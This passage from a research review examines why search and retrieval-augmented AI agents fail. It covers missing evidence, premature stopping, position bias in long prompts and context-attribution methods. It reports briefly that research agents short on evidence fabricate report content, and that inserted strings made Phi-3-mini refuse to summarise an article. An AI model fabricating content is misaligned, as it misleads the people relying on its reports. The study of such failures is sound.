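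*ScholarCatalyst* shows that a passage can look unreachable when another query would find it. The retriever's top 100 results covered 70% of the gold papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest. The retriever may not explain all of those misses, because in one case a follow-up query brought up a gold paper that the retriever had ranked below 100th.

### A list of open sub-questions

Wei and colleagues applied this argument by comparing two agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The first, A-RAG, could search by keyword, search by similarity of meaning, and read a chosen chunk of text. The second had the same tools and collection, and also kept a running list of the sub-questions that the answer depends on, which the researchers call a requirement register.

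The second agent begins with one search on the original question and writes its list from the results. Each entry has a status, a short note on the evidence so far, and the passages that support it. The agent picks an open entry and builds a query from the original question, the entry and the note. When results come back, it updates the relevant entries. Program code outside the model stops the agent from removing an open entry without a stated reason and keeps every supporting passage on record. The agent answers once no entry is open, or gives a partial answer if its search budget runs out first.

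The list helps most when one fact is needed to find the next. For one question, the agent had to find the day of a feast in a city identified only as the headquarters of the one music company larger than a particular song's record label. Once the agent had recorded the city, Santa Monica, it could search for the feast there. A-RAG kept searching more broadly and collected irrelevant text.

Wei and colleagues ran both agents on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, once with each of two retrievers, and gave every wrong answer a single label.

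| Wrong answers | MiniLM retriever, no list | MiniLM retriever, with list | Qwen3 retriever, no list | Qwen3 retriever, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Agent gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Scoring dispute | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Total | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

(A scoring dispute is a case where the output contained the recorded answer but the model acting as judge marked it wrong.)

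With the list, failures labelled as missing evidence fell by 148 with one retriever and by 109 with the other, but total errors fell by only 18 and 5. The agent more often gave up or declared a sub-question settled before it had the evidence. Total errors with the first retriever may have fallen by somewhat more than 18, because the main accuracy results put the agent with the list at 50.2% correct, which would mean 498 wrong answers instead of 533. Either way, increases in other errors offset most of the drop in missing-evidence failures.

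Wei and colleagues point out that the two agents failed on different questions, so the fall of 148 is only a net change and doesn't show how many failures poor searching had caused. The list could have led to right answers on 200 questions the first agent had failed and wrong answers on 52 it had answered correctly. Any number of the 234 remaining failures could also be due to passages the agent never searched for, since failing twice to find something doesn't show that it was out of reach.

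The labels add an uncertainty in the other direction. If the second agent settled a sub-question too early, its wrong answer counts as a reasoning error even when a passage was still missing. If that were true of all 138 of its reasoning errors with the first retriever, it would have had 372 wrong answers without full evidence, only 10 fewer than A-RAG's 382. The published counts don't show how many of the 138 were missing a passage. Each passage that the second agent recovered was still provably reachable, but the table doesn't show what share of all failures came from bad searching.

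There is better evidence that the list itself helped. The second agent's higher accuracy on MuSiQue might be due to its reading more text than A-RAG, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it read about the same amount and still scored 14.5 percentage points higher. Even a list that the agent wrote once and never updated raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 44.9% to 48.3%, so much of the benefit seems to come from simply writing down the sub-questions. Long chains remained hard, and with the first retriever, missing evidence accounted for 37% of the second agent's failures on questions that link two facts and 55% on those that link four.

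### Found but not opened

Wei and colleagues check whether a search ever returned a passage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, also check whether the agent opened it, and they sort wrong answers into three groups. In a *retrieval failure*, no gold page appeared in any search result. In a *selection failure*, at least one gold page appeared, but the agent didn't open any. In a *synthesis failure*, the agent opened a gold page and still answered wrongly.

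In one selection failure, the correct answer was Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque in India. Three of the four gold pages were in the agent's results, but the agent opened only sections of a page listing the world's largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". In a synthesis failure, the agent opened a section that contained the correct answer, "Red", but replied "white".

Which failure is more common depends on the collection. Wang and colleagues tested a conventional agent that opens whole pages and their own agent, which can search titles and headings and open single sections. They used a set of questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions combine several clues to something obscure. Retrieval failures accounted for 42.7–46.5% of all questions in that set. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where a gold page nearly always appeared in the results, synthesis failures accounted for 48.2–60.1%.

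That last range probably overstates how often the agents reasoned badly. An error goes in the synthesis group if the agent opened even one gold page, but these are multi-hop questions, so the agent may never have opened the other page it needed. The exact-match scoring also rejects right answers that are worded differently.

A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues gives firmer evidence about selection because it removed only the 25-word snippets from their agent's results and left the search, the ranking and the pages unchanged. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points across the three collections, even though the agent made more calls to the model. Without the snippets, the agent apparently could not tell which section was worth opening, although a few snippets may also have supplied facts that it used directly.

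*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) distinguishes failing to find the right document from failing to find the right page within it. Of 3,273 errors by systems searching document collections, 35.7% came from never retrieving the right document, 23.0% from finding the document but not the page, and 28.8% from reaching the right page and still answering wrongly. In the other 12.6%, the system gave no answer. Among the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of missing the document (4.0%) and the highest rate of wrong answers from the right page. This doesn't make it the worst at reading, because an agent that finds the right document more often also reaches the right page more often and has more chances to answer wrongly from it.

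Comparing runs that opened the evidence with runs that didn't can also mislead because questions whose evidence is hard to find may be harder to answer. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) had four open-weight agents answer clinical questions drawn from newly published Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials. Answers failed in 2.3% of cases when the agent had read the relevant review and in 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. But the agents' own searches determined which reviews they read, so the difference may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. In a second test, Gumus hid the reviews and everything published after their search dates. Average scores fell from between 0.839 and 0.895 out of 1 to between 0.320 and 0.570. Gumus controlled access to the evidence in this test, but the task also changed, because the agents now had to weigh the individual trials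 instead of reporting a finished review.

### Following one lead too far

A search can also fail before the agent is looking for any particular page. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 300 problems from each of three benchmarks and had GPT-4.1 and human experts label each failed run by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, about 78% of the failures were exploration failures, in which the agent never established a reliable direction for its search. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, only about 6% were exploration failures, and more of the failures came at the final synthesis.

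Labelling by the earliest error avoids counting one mistake several times, but when a run starts badly, it attributes everything afterwards to exploration, including any bad reasoning. Calling an error "unrecoverable" is also a judgement, since the agent might still have recovered.

The agents' queries support the idea that BrowseComp gives a search more ways to go wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran each question five times and measured how much the queries overlapped between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. On BrowseComp, the overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third, so the same agent soon searched for quite different things when given the same question. On the other two benchmarks, the overlap was still above 0.54 by the third round.

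Runs on BrowseComp succeeded most often when they investigated specific candidates and switched between them. Runs that investigated specific candidates but rarely switched succeeded only 25% of the time, and runs that switched often without investigating specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time. Zhou and colleagues then built a system that starts up to five separate searches, each from a different hypothesis, and compares what they find. The system raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running the ordinary agent five times and taking its most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from starting more than once. This is consistent with single runs often failing because they get stuck on an early lead.

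### Reached but not delivered

Even when a system can reach the right document, the model may not receive the part that matters. *MemTrace* tested 13 memory systems, partly with questions about how a fact had changed over time. For 300 questions, the researchers checked whether a simple retriever returned the conversation containing the gold evidence. In the main comparison, it did so for 279 questions, of which the memory system had answered 220 wrongly. Across all 13 systems, the share of wrong answers among those 279 ranged from 69.2% to 88.2%.

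*MemTrace* concludes that the main bottleneck is using evidence, not retrieving it, because failures with reachable evidence were about ten times as common as failures without it. But it counts many steps that happen before the model reads anything as part of using evidence. Most of the systems did not use the test retriever, so it may have found conversations that they missed. Conversations are also long, so a system that finds the right one may still pass the model the wrong extract. It may also pass on two job titles without showing which came first.

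When the researchers put the gold memories directly into the prompt, the model answered 80.4–83.9% of each system's failed questions correctly. In most of these cases, it could draw the right conclusion once the evidence was clearly presented. For systems that select what the model sees, many of these errors are evidence-gathering failures under the definitions used here, although *MemTrace* classifies them as use errors. Three of the 13 systems put the whole visible history into the prompt, so their errors must have arisen inside the context. *MemTrace* acknowledges that the ten-to-one ratio depends on the single retriever used in the test.

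### Stopping too early and too late

An agent may answer before it has collected all the evidence that the task requires, which Yu and colleagues call *premature stopping*. They gave two models the same search and fetch tools and had GPT-5 label the runs. GPT-5-mini stopped prematurely in 20 of 100 runs on BrowseComp, 41 of 103 on GAIA and 75 of 100 on XBench-DS, another set of search tasks. The figures for MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model built for research tasks, were 4, 12 and 1, but it wrote ineffective queries in 47 of its BrowseComp runs. Since the tools were the same, the difference in stopping seems to come from the models.

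A premature stop doesn't always produce a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini got 41% of the XBench-DS questions right, but 75 of its 100 runs carried the premature-stopping label. Even if the other 25 runs were all correct, at least 16 of the labeled runs must have been correct too. The model may have already known those answers or guessed well. Counting premature stops therefore overstates the errors they cause, just as counting incomplete retrievals does.

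Agents in other settings also often answer too early. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, cites an earlier benchmark in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites work showing that models may decide when to stop based on superficial cues such as the number of turns taken.

An agent's own statement that it has searched enough is not a reliable sign either. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shop on sites designed to steer them towards poor choices. In failed runs, the agent often compared only a few visible options and chose a product that met the buyer's basic requirements. An agent that stops at the first few acceptable results lets whoever controls the ranking choose its evidence. Agents in successful runs searched more widely, but agents in both groups frequently said they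 had searched enough.

When an agent writing a long report searches too little, the result may be fabricated content. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, analysed about 1,000 reports by research agents and attributed 16.3% of the failures to gathering too little outside information. This failure tended to occur together with fabricated content, the most common failure at 19%. An agent that has found nothing for a section it must write may invent the content, though the correlation doesn't show that one failure caused the other.

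Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep querying a search tool after judging its results useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that could fail by returning paragraphs from unrelated questions. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer once in 284 cases. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right 114 times.

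Telling the smaller models how many actions they had left did make them answer, but the deadline prompted those answers rather than the evidence. Most came on the last action allowed, and when the researchers doubled the limit, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth with no improvement in accuracy.

The two mistakes are compatible. The paragraphs in this experiment were easy to recognise as irrelevant. An agent that stops searching too early usually has relevant but incomplete results, and it has to know what is missing to notice the gap. Wei and colleagues' second agent had its requirements in writing and still declared some of them settled too soon.

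### Choosing a query is already reasoning

To write its next query, an agent has to work out what it still needs to know, which candidate best fits the clues, and what a useful page would say. A mistake in any of these is a reasoning error that results in a missing passage. Many of the exploration failures on BrowseComp are of this kind, and so is the North Star case. They still count as evidence-gathering failures because the passage was missing from the context, but that label doesn't identify which ability the model lacked. A model that reasoned better might have found the passage with the same search engine.

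Even the line between unreachable and unasked passages depends on reasoning. If any string counts as a possible query, almost nothing in a working index is unreachable, because searching for a passage's opening sentence would usually retrieve it. But an agent that has never seen the passage can't write that query. Wei and colleagues therefore consider only queries the agent could have issued, but which queries those are depends on what the agent can infer from the evidence it already has. Their experiment avoids this problem for the passages it recovered, because the same model wrote the queries that retrieved them.

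This also limits what a gold-evidence test can show. If a model receives both Douglass passages and names his wife, the test shows that it can combine them, but not that it would search for the second after finding only the first. To test that, a researcher would have to stop the run after the first passage and grade the next query instead of the answer.

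## Evidence in the prompt that the model does not find

Even when a search returns the right passage and the system puts all of it in the prompt, the model may answer as though it weren't there. The search log would not show this, so researchers use *position tests*. They keep the question and the documents the same, change the position in the prompt of the document that contains the answer, and measure accuracy at each position.

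### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known position test in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They placed this paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the passages that a search engine rated most relevant among those without the answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models of the time answered correctly with 19 distractors.

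| Model | No documents | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored better when the answer document was near the start or end of the prompt than when it was in the middle. With the answer in tenth place, it did worse than with no documents at all, so the 19 distractors lowered its score by more than the answer document raised it. Xia's ratio, the share of the answer document's benefit that remains when the distractors are present, is 0.61 with the answer in first place, 0.22 in last place and −0.07 in tenth.

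A test that only compares scores across positions can miss a model's failure to find passages if it overlooks them equally often everywhere, because its score would stay flat. Claude-1.3's scores, for example, differed by only about 4 points between its best and worst positions, but even its best score was 16 points lower than when it was given the answer document alone.

Liu and colleagues tested some simple explanations for the curve. Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which are much easier to dismiss than close matches, raised accuracy but did not remove the curve. Shuffling the distractors and telling the model that their order was random did not remove it either. The curve also appeared in a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

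The researchers then reduced the task to matching. The prompt held up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. This requires no interpretation, so most errors should be failures to locate the pair. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect. With 300 pairs, a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% when the pair was in the worst position, but 100% when the question came before the pairs as well as after them. When the question comes only at the end, the model has to process every pair before it reaches the identifier it has to match. Repeating the question hardly changed the curve for the Wikipedia documents, which suggests that matching was not the only problem there.

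### Position tests on newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test in four languages, with 500 questions in each. The table shows the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst positions, with long reasoning switched off.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
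| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023 was 22 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer models' improvement, because Li and colleagues picked their distractors at random instead of choosing close matches. On the other hand, a 2-point gap is about ten questions out of 500, and chance alone will usually produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores. Most of the models still did slightly better at the ends than in the middle, so a faint U-shape seems to remain.

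Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 to reason at length before answering flattened their curves further. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Li and colleagues examined the 65 questions on which reasoning helped. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of them, and had cited documents but not the most relevant one in 27.7%. They could not explain the rest. Only the second group looks like a failure to find evidence, so some of the errors that reasoning corrects in a position test are probably inference failures.

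Models have also become very good at finding a single planted sentence in a long text, a task known as *needle in a haystack*. *MISA* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2 in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, wherever the sentence is placed.

### From 96% to 8%

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect. The researchers put a grade-school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt. At 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. But this test moved the question itself, not the evidence for it, and the rest of the prompt consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions. When the researchers replaced these with neutral prose, MiMo solved 98% at the end and 100% in the middle.

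The table gives accuracy at 64,000 tokens, first at the end and then in the middle, on 50 problems per condition. (DeepSeek-V3.2's prompts were slightly shorter, to leave it room to reason.)

| Model | Among solved problems | Among unanswered problems | Among neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
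| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% | not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% | not reported |

Among the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the errors on problems in the middle of the prompt matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of the errors on problems at the end. In the 8,000-token prompts with worked solutions, all of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to the last problem in the prompt, so the model had apparently mistaken that problem for its task.

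The 2-point gap for GPT-5.2 and the 88-point gap for MiMo-v2-Flash are therefore compatible. The prompts differed greatly in length, since twenty passages of the size used in 2023 come to only about 3,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash's loss among solved problems grew from 12 points at 8,000 tokens to 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the model lost nothing in 64,000 tokens of neutral prose. The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues always ended the prompt with the question, which specified what to look for, while the maths test required a model to work out which of many similar problems to solve. The models differ too, as the table shows. No experiment has changed these three factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

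*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tests the role of the surrounding text more directly, by holding the length of the prompt and the position of the evidence fixed. Models had to retrieve a code from a statement in the prompt, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". With neutral filler around the statement, four of five small models were right at least 96% of the time, one of them in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. That model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was replaced with statements of the same form as the code statement.

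Most of this loss came from rival statements, which gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was between 97% and 100% without a rival and between 25% and 52% with at least one. These errors are little evidence about whether the model found the original statement, because the rivals have the same form and a reader who found all of them could only guess which was right. Similar statements about other things barely lowered accuracy at these lengths. Every longer prompt contained a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how those other statements would affect accuracy there.

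None of these position tests covers the leading models of late 2026, and developers' own reports may not provide the missing results. Zhang and colleagues checked the official material for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in May 2026 and found that none of the main results tables included a long-context benchmark from the seven families they tracked. Those tables reported scores on coding and web-browsing tasks, which don't show whether a model's accuracy depends on where the evidence appears in the prompt.

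### Architecture, position encoding and training data

The way these models are built may explain part of this. *Causal masking* lets each token take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. A *residual connection* in each layer keeps a token's existing content and adds the output of attention to it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out what these two features do before training, when the weights are random and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and all earlier tokens.

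Three tokens and two layers are enough to show the idea. With one layer of attention alone, the third token draws equally on all three, so position makes no difference. In the second layer it again draws equally on all three, but half of the second token's content now comes from the first. The third token's final content therefore comes 61% from the original first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. If half of every layer's output comes through the residual connection, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now contributes least, because the first feeds into every token after it and the last keeps much of its own content.

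For a long prompt and *H* layers of attention alone, the influence on the final token of a token at position *x*, measured from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere. With two or more layers it grows without limit towards the start of the prompt and falls to zero at the end, where residual connections add a separate spike. Chowdhury compared the full theory with an untrained 24-layer network, Qwen2-0.5B, by measuring how sensitive the final token's internal state was to each input token. The predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99. The U-shape remained after training, and the ratio of its highest to its lowest point grew from about 100 to about 1,000.

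This does not prove that trained models will miss evidence in the middle. Chowdhury measures sensitivity, and a model may need only a weak signal to copy a name correctly. Chowdhury says that the measurement does not directly capture retrieval accuracy and that training might overcome the bias, although the paper's conclusion also calls the phenomenon a "structural inevitability". Chowdhury examines only one trained model, and it is very small. The theory also describes attention before it has learned to respond to content, which a model must do to locate a passage.

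Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a related theory on ten trained models, the largest with 176 billion parameters. They measured the split between attention and the residual connection in each layer instead of assuming a fixed one. The average distance between their predicted influence profiles and the measured ones was 0.09 of the prompt's length, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. In six models they also rescaled the output of attention, and the influence of early and late tokens shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence about where influence comes from, but they leave its connection to wrong answers for future work.

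Their theory includes a third force, *position encoding*, which is the information a model receives about the order of its tokens. Common methods favour nearby tokens and so give more influence to the end of the prompt. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that this can also affect answers. After they trained Vicuna-7B to read the middle better, its accuracy still rose as the relevant information moved towards the end of the prompt. Compressing the encoded distances between tokens flattened this slope. The same change deepened the U-shape in the original model, so position encoding was only one of the forces affecting accuracy.

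Training data may teach a position bias of its own. Suppose a model trains on search results in ranked order, with the most misleading distractors at the top. A promising document near the top is then more likely to be a decoy than an equally promising one further down. Ma and colleagues show that the best possible reader of such data scores the document in place *j* as

log r_j = log π(j) + log [F₁(x_j) / F₀,j(x_j)] + constant

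Here r_j is the probability that document j holds the answer, and π(j) is how often the answer appears in position j during training. The fraction is the likelihood of the document's text if it is the answer document, divided by its likelihood if it is a distractor in position j. The fraction is smaller in positions where distractors resemble answers, so the reader learns to discount those positions. If the answer appears equally often in every position and the distractors are in random order, position carries no information and the best reader ignores it.

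Results from real training matched the prediction. Vicuna-7B, trained with distractors in ranked order, scored 53.3% when the answer document came first and 67.5% when it came last. With shuffled distractors, the scores were 62.2% and 65.3%. The model was then trained on 2,287 shuffled examples to reproduce the answers it gave when it saw the answer document alone. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 64.6% when the answer document was tenth, but fell 4 points when it was first. This training adjusted an add-on equal to 0.25% of the model's parameters and did not change the architecture. So whatever bias the architecture creates, training can still change a model's accuracy when the answer is in the middle.

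The effect of the evidence's position on accuracy also varies between models. *LongCrafter* (2026) compares copies of two open-weight models trained on different datasets. Copies trained on its own dataset found the evidence almost perfectly at every position tested. With other datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the evidence moved later, to about 71% for one model and 40% for the other. By contrast, large models reading natural text usually find evidence more reliably near the end than near the beginning, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

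### What moving a passage can show

If a model reliably answers a question when the relevant passage comes first in the prompt and reliably fails when the same passage comes tenth, it can evidently understand the passage and draw the conclusion, so the change in accuracy points to a problem accessing the passage. This pattern rules out a failed search and a question that is too hard, but it does not establish that the model overlooked the passage.

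In some systems, the model cannot reach every passage in the prompt. *Sparse attention* saves computation by letting the model attend to only a selected part of a long prompt. *MISA* reports tests of a method that selects text in whole blocks, and that method missed some needles at intermediate depths once the prompt exceeded about 32,000 tokens. If the selection drops the block containing the needle, the model can't use it, and the error is a failure of evidence-gathering.

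Ordinary attention gives less clear evidence. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) examines questions that a version of Vicuna-7B got wrong when the answer document was tenth of 20. The model paid more attention to documents at both ends regardless of their content, and its wrong answers drew heavily on the first document. But it also paid more attention to the tenth position when the answer document was there than when another document was. The researchers used a dummy document to estimate how much attention each position gets by default, then subtracted that amount. When documents were ranked by the remaining attention, the answer document was in the top three 68% of the time, compared with 21% before the subtraction. The model's internal state therefore contained usable information about relevance, but the bias toward the ends had obscured it.

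Moving the answer document from first place to tenth also puts a distractor in first place. A model that relies on whatever comes first will then rely on the distractor, so accuracy would fall even if the model read the answer document just as well in tenth place. If a model has learned from ranked search results to discount documents in certain positions, it may also read the answer document there but give it too little weight, which is closer to an inference failure than to a locating failure.

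Position can affect accuracy even when the model has very little text to search. Li and colleagues also tested models on multiple-choice questions with the correct option in a fixed position. With five example questions in the prompt, each answered with just a letter, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from (A) to (B). Four short options next to the question are hard to overlook, so the model was probably biased toward a label. With the same examples, GPT-5.2's largest gap between positions was 2.2 points. When the examples included written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's largest gap was only 5.5 points.

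*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticises the idea that a system short of space should cut the middle of a prompt first. Models have trouble using passages there, but they may still use them, and cutting them can remove the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tried to test the positional explanation by repeating the problem, either with both copies in the middle or with one in the middle and one at the end. The table shows accuracy at 8,000 tokens for four of their nine models. The problem was placed among solved problems for Qwen2.5-7B and among unanswered ones for the other three.

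| Model | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |

With a copy at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their scores for the end position. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested came within 2 points of their end-position scores, but Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX fell short by 10 and 12 points.

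Zhang and colleagues describe this duplicate-at-the-end probe as a consistency check that does not isolate a mechanism, because the extra copy makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more prominent at once. The probe is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that ignored the middle copy would score the same as with a single copy at the end. The recovery therefore mainly confirms that the model can solve the problem when it comes last, which the tests with the problem at the end had already shown.

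The two copies in the middle are more informative, because neither is at the end. They made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B but raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92%, so distance from the end alone can't have caused most of Kimi k2.5's failures. The repetition may have shown the model which problem to solve, because a problem that appears twice stands out among problems that appear once.

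## Which passages the answer depended on

Removing a passage tests whether an answer depended on it more directly than moving the passage does, because moving it can change the answer without showing what the answer was based on. Suppose a model answers that Helen Pitts married the publisher of *The North Star*. If deleting a sentence about Pitts makes that answer far less likely, the answer depended on that sentence. *Context attribution* extends this test to the whole context by estimating how much each part caused a given output.

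### Causing a statement and supporting it

A passage can cause a model to make a statement without supporting that statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which looks for the passages that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for passages that support it. Suppose the context mentions that William Cooper Nell wrote for The North Star, and the model misreads this and answers that Nell published it. Contributive attribution should find the sentence about Nell, while corroborative attribution finds nothing because no passage supports the claim.

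A passage can also support a statement without causing it. If a model learned during training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it may write this whether or not a retrieved document supports it.

In one experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted strings of text into Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse to summarise them. When the model refused to summarise the article on Tupper Lake in New York, attribution traced the refusal not to the inserted string but to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the inserted string. The sentence about the protester had caused the refusal, though it makes little sense to ask which sentence supports a refusal.

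### Removing sentences at random

The simplest way to look for causes is *leave-one-out*, which removes each sentence in turn and measures the effect. This takes one run of the model per sentence, and a Wikipedia article can have hundreds. ContextCite removes many sentences at once and works out their separate effects afterwards:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random subset, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
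3. Compute the probability, p, that the model would give its original answer word for word from what remains. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limits, so a linear model can predict them more naturally.
5. Repeat with other random subsets, 32 or more in all.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remained, and read its weights as scores.

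The linear model has the form

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where d is the number of sentences, v_i is 1 if sentence i remained and 0 if not, and w_i is that sentence's score. A positive score means that the sentence made the answer more likely, and a negative score means that it made the answer less likely. The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also keeps the number of runs low, since the number needed grows in proportion to how many sentences matter, but only with the logarithm of how many there are. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

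The same runs can also score a single statement within a longer answer. In that case, step 3 uses the probability of the statement given the context and everything the model wrote before it.

To compare methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the k sentences that each method scores highest and measure how far the original answer's log-probability falls. This is the *top-k log-probability drop*:

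log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the top k sentences)

If removing the top three sentences cuts the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the top-3 drop is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.1. A larger drop means the method found sentences that mattered more. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input) and similarity of meaning. Average attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so a researcher could not rely on it for an untested model.

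ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to provably approximate every leave-one-out score at once, under certain assumptions about the model's stability.

### Predicting the effects from attention

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do the removals in advance to reduce the computation needed. Each layer of a model contains several *attention heads*, each with its own set of attention weights. Some heads indicate much more reliably than others what the model used, so averaging all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest. In a passage about an American football game, Phi-3.5-mini listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attended strongly to those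 three numbers in the passage, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of passage i is

score_i = Σ θ_h × A_h(i)

where the sum covers every head h in every layer. A_h(i) is the attention that head h pays to the passage while the model writes the statement, and θ_h is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of many training prompts and adjusts each θ_h until the scores predict the measured effects as well as possible.

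Training AT2 took about 64,000 runs of the model, with 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, so AT2 needs less total computation than 32-run ContextCite after about 2,000 answers. It performed about as well as ContextCite-style attribution with many removals, and better than attribution based on average attention or gradients. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

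Attention can therefore be good evidence of what an answer depended on, if someone first checks each head against the effects of removing text. But because AT2 is trained on those effects, it can also miss dependence that removing text doesn't reveal.

### Reading the scores of a wrong answer

Suppose the context contains biographies of both Nell and Douglass, and the model answers "Sarah Jane Emery". A high score for the sentence about Nell's work on the newspaper means the model relied on it and probably misread it, which suggests an inference failure. A score near zero for Douglass's biography means that removing it left the wrong answer just as likely. This suggests the model did not use the biography, which would make the error an evidence-gathering failure.

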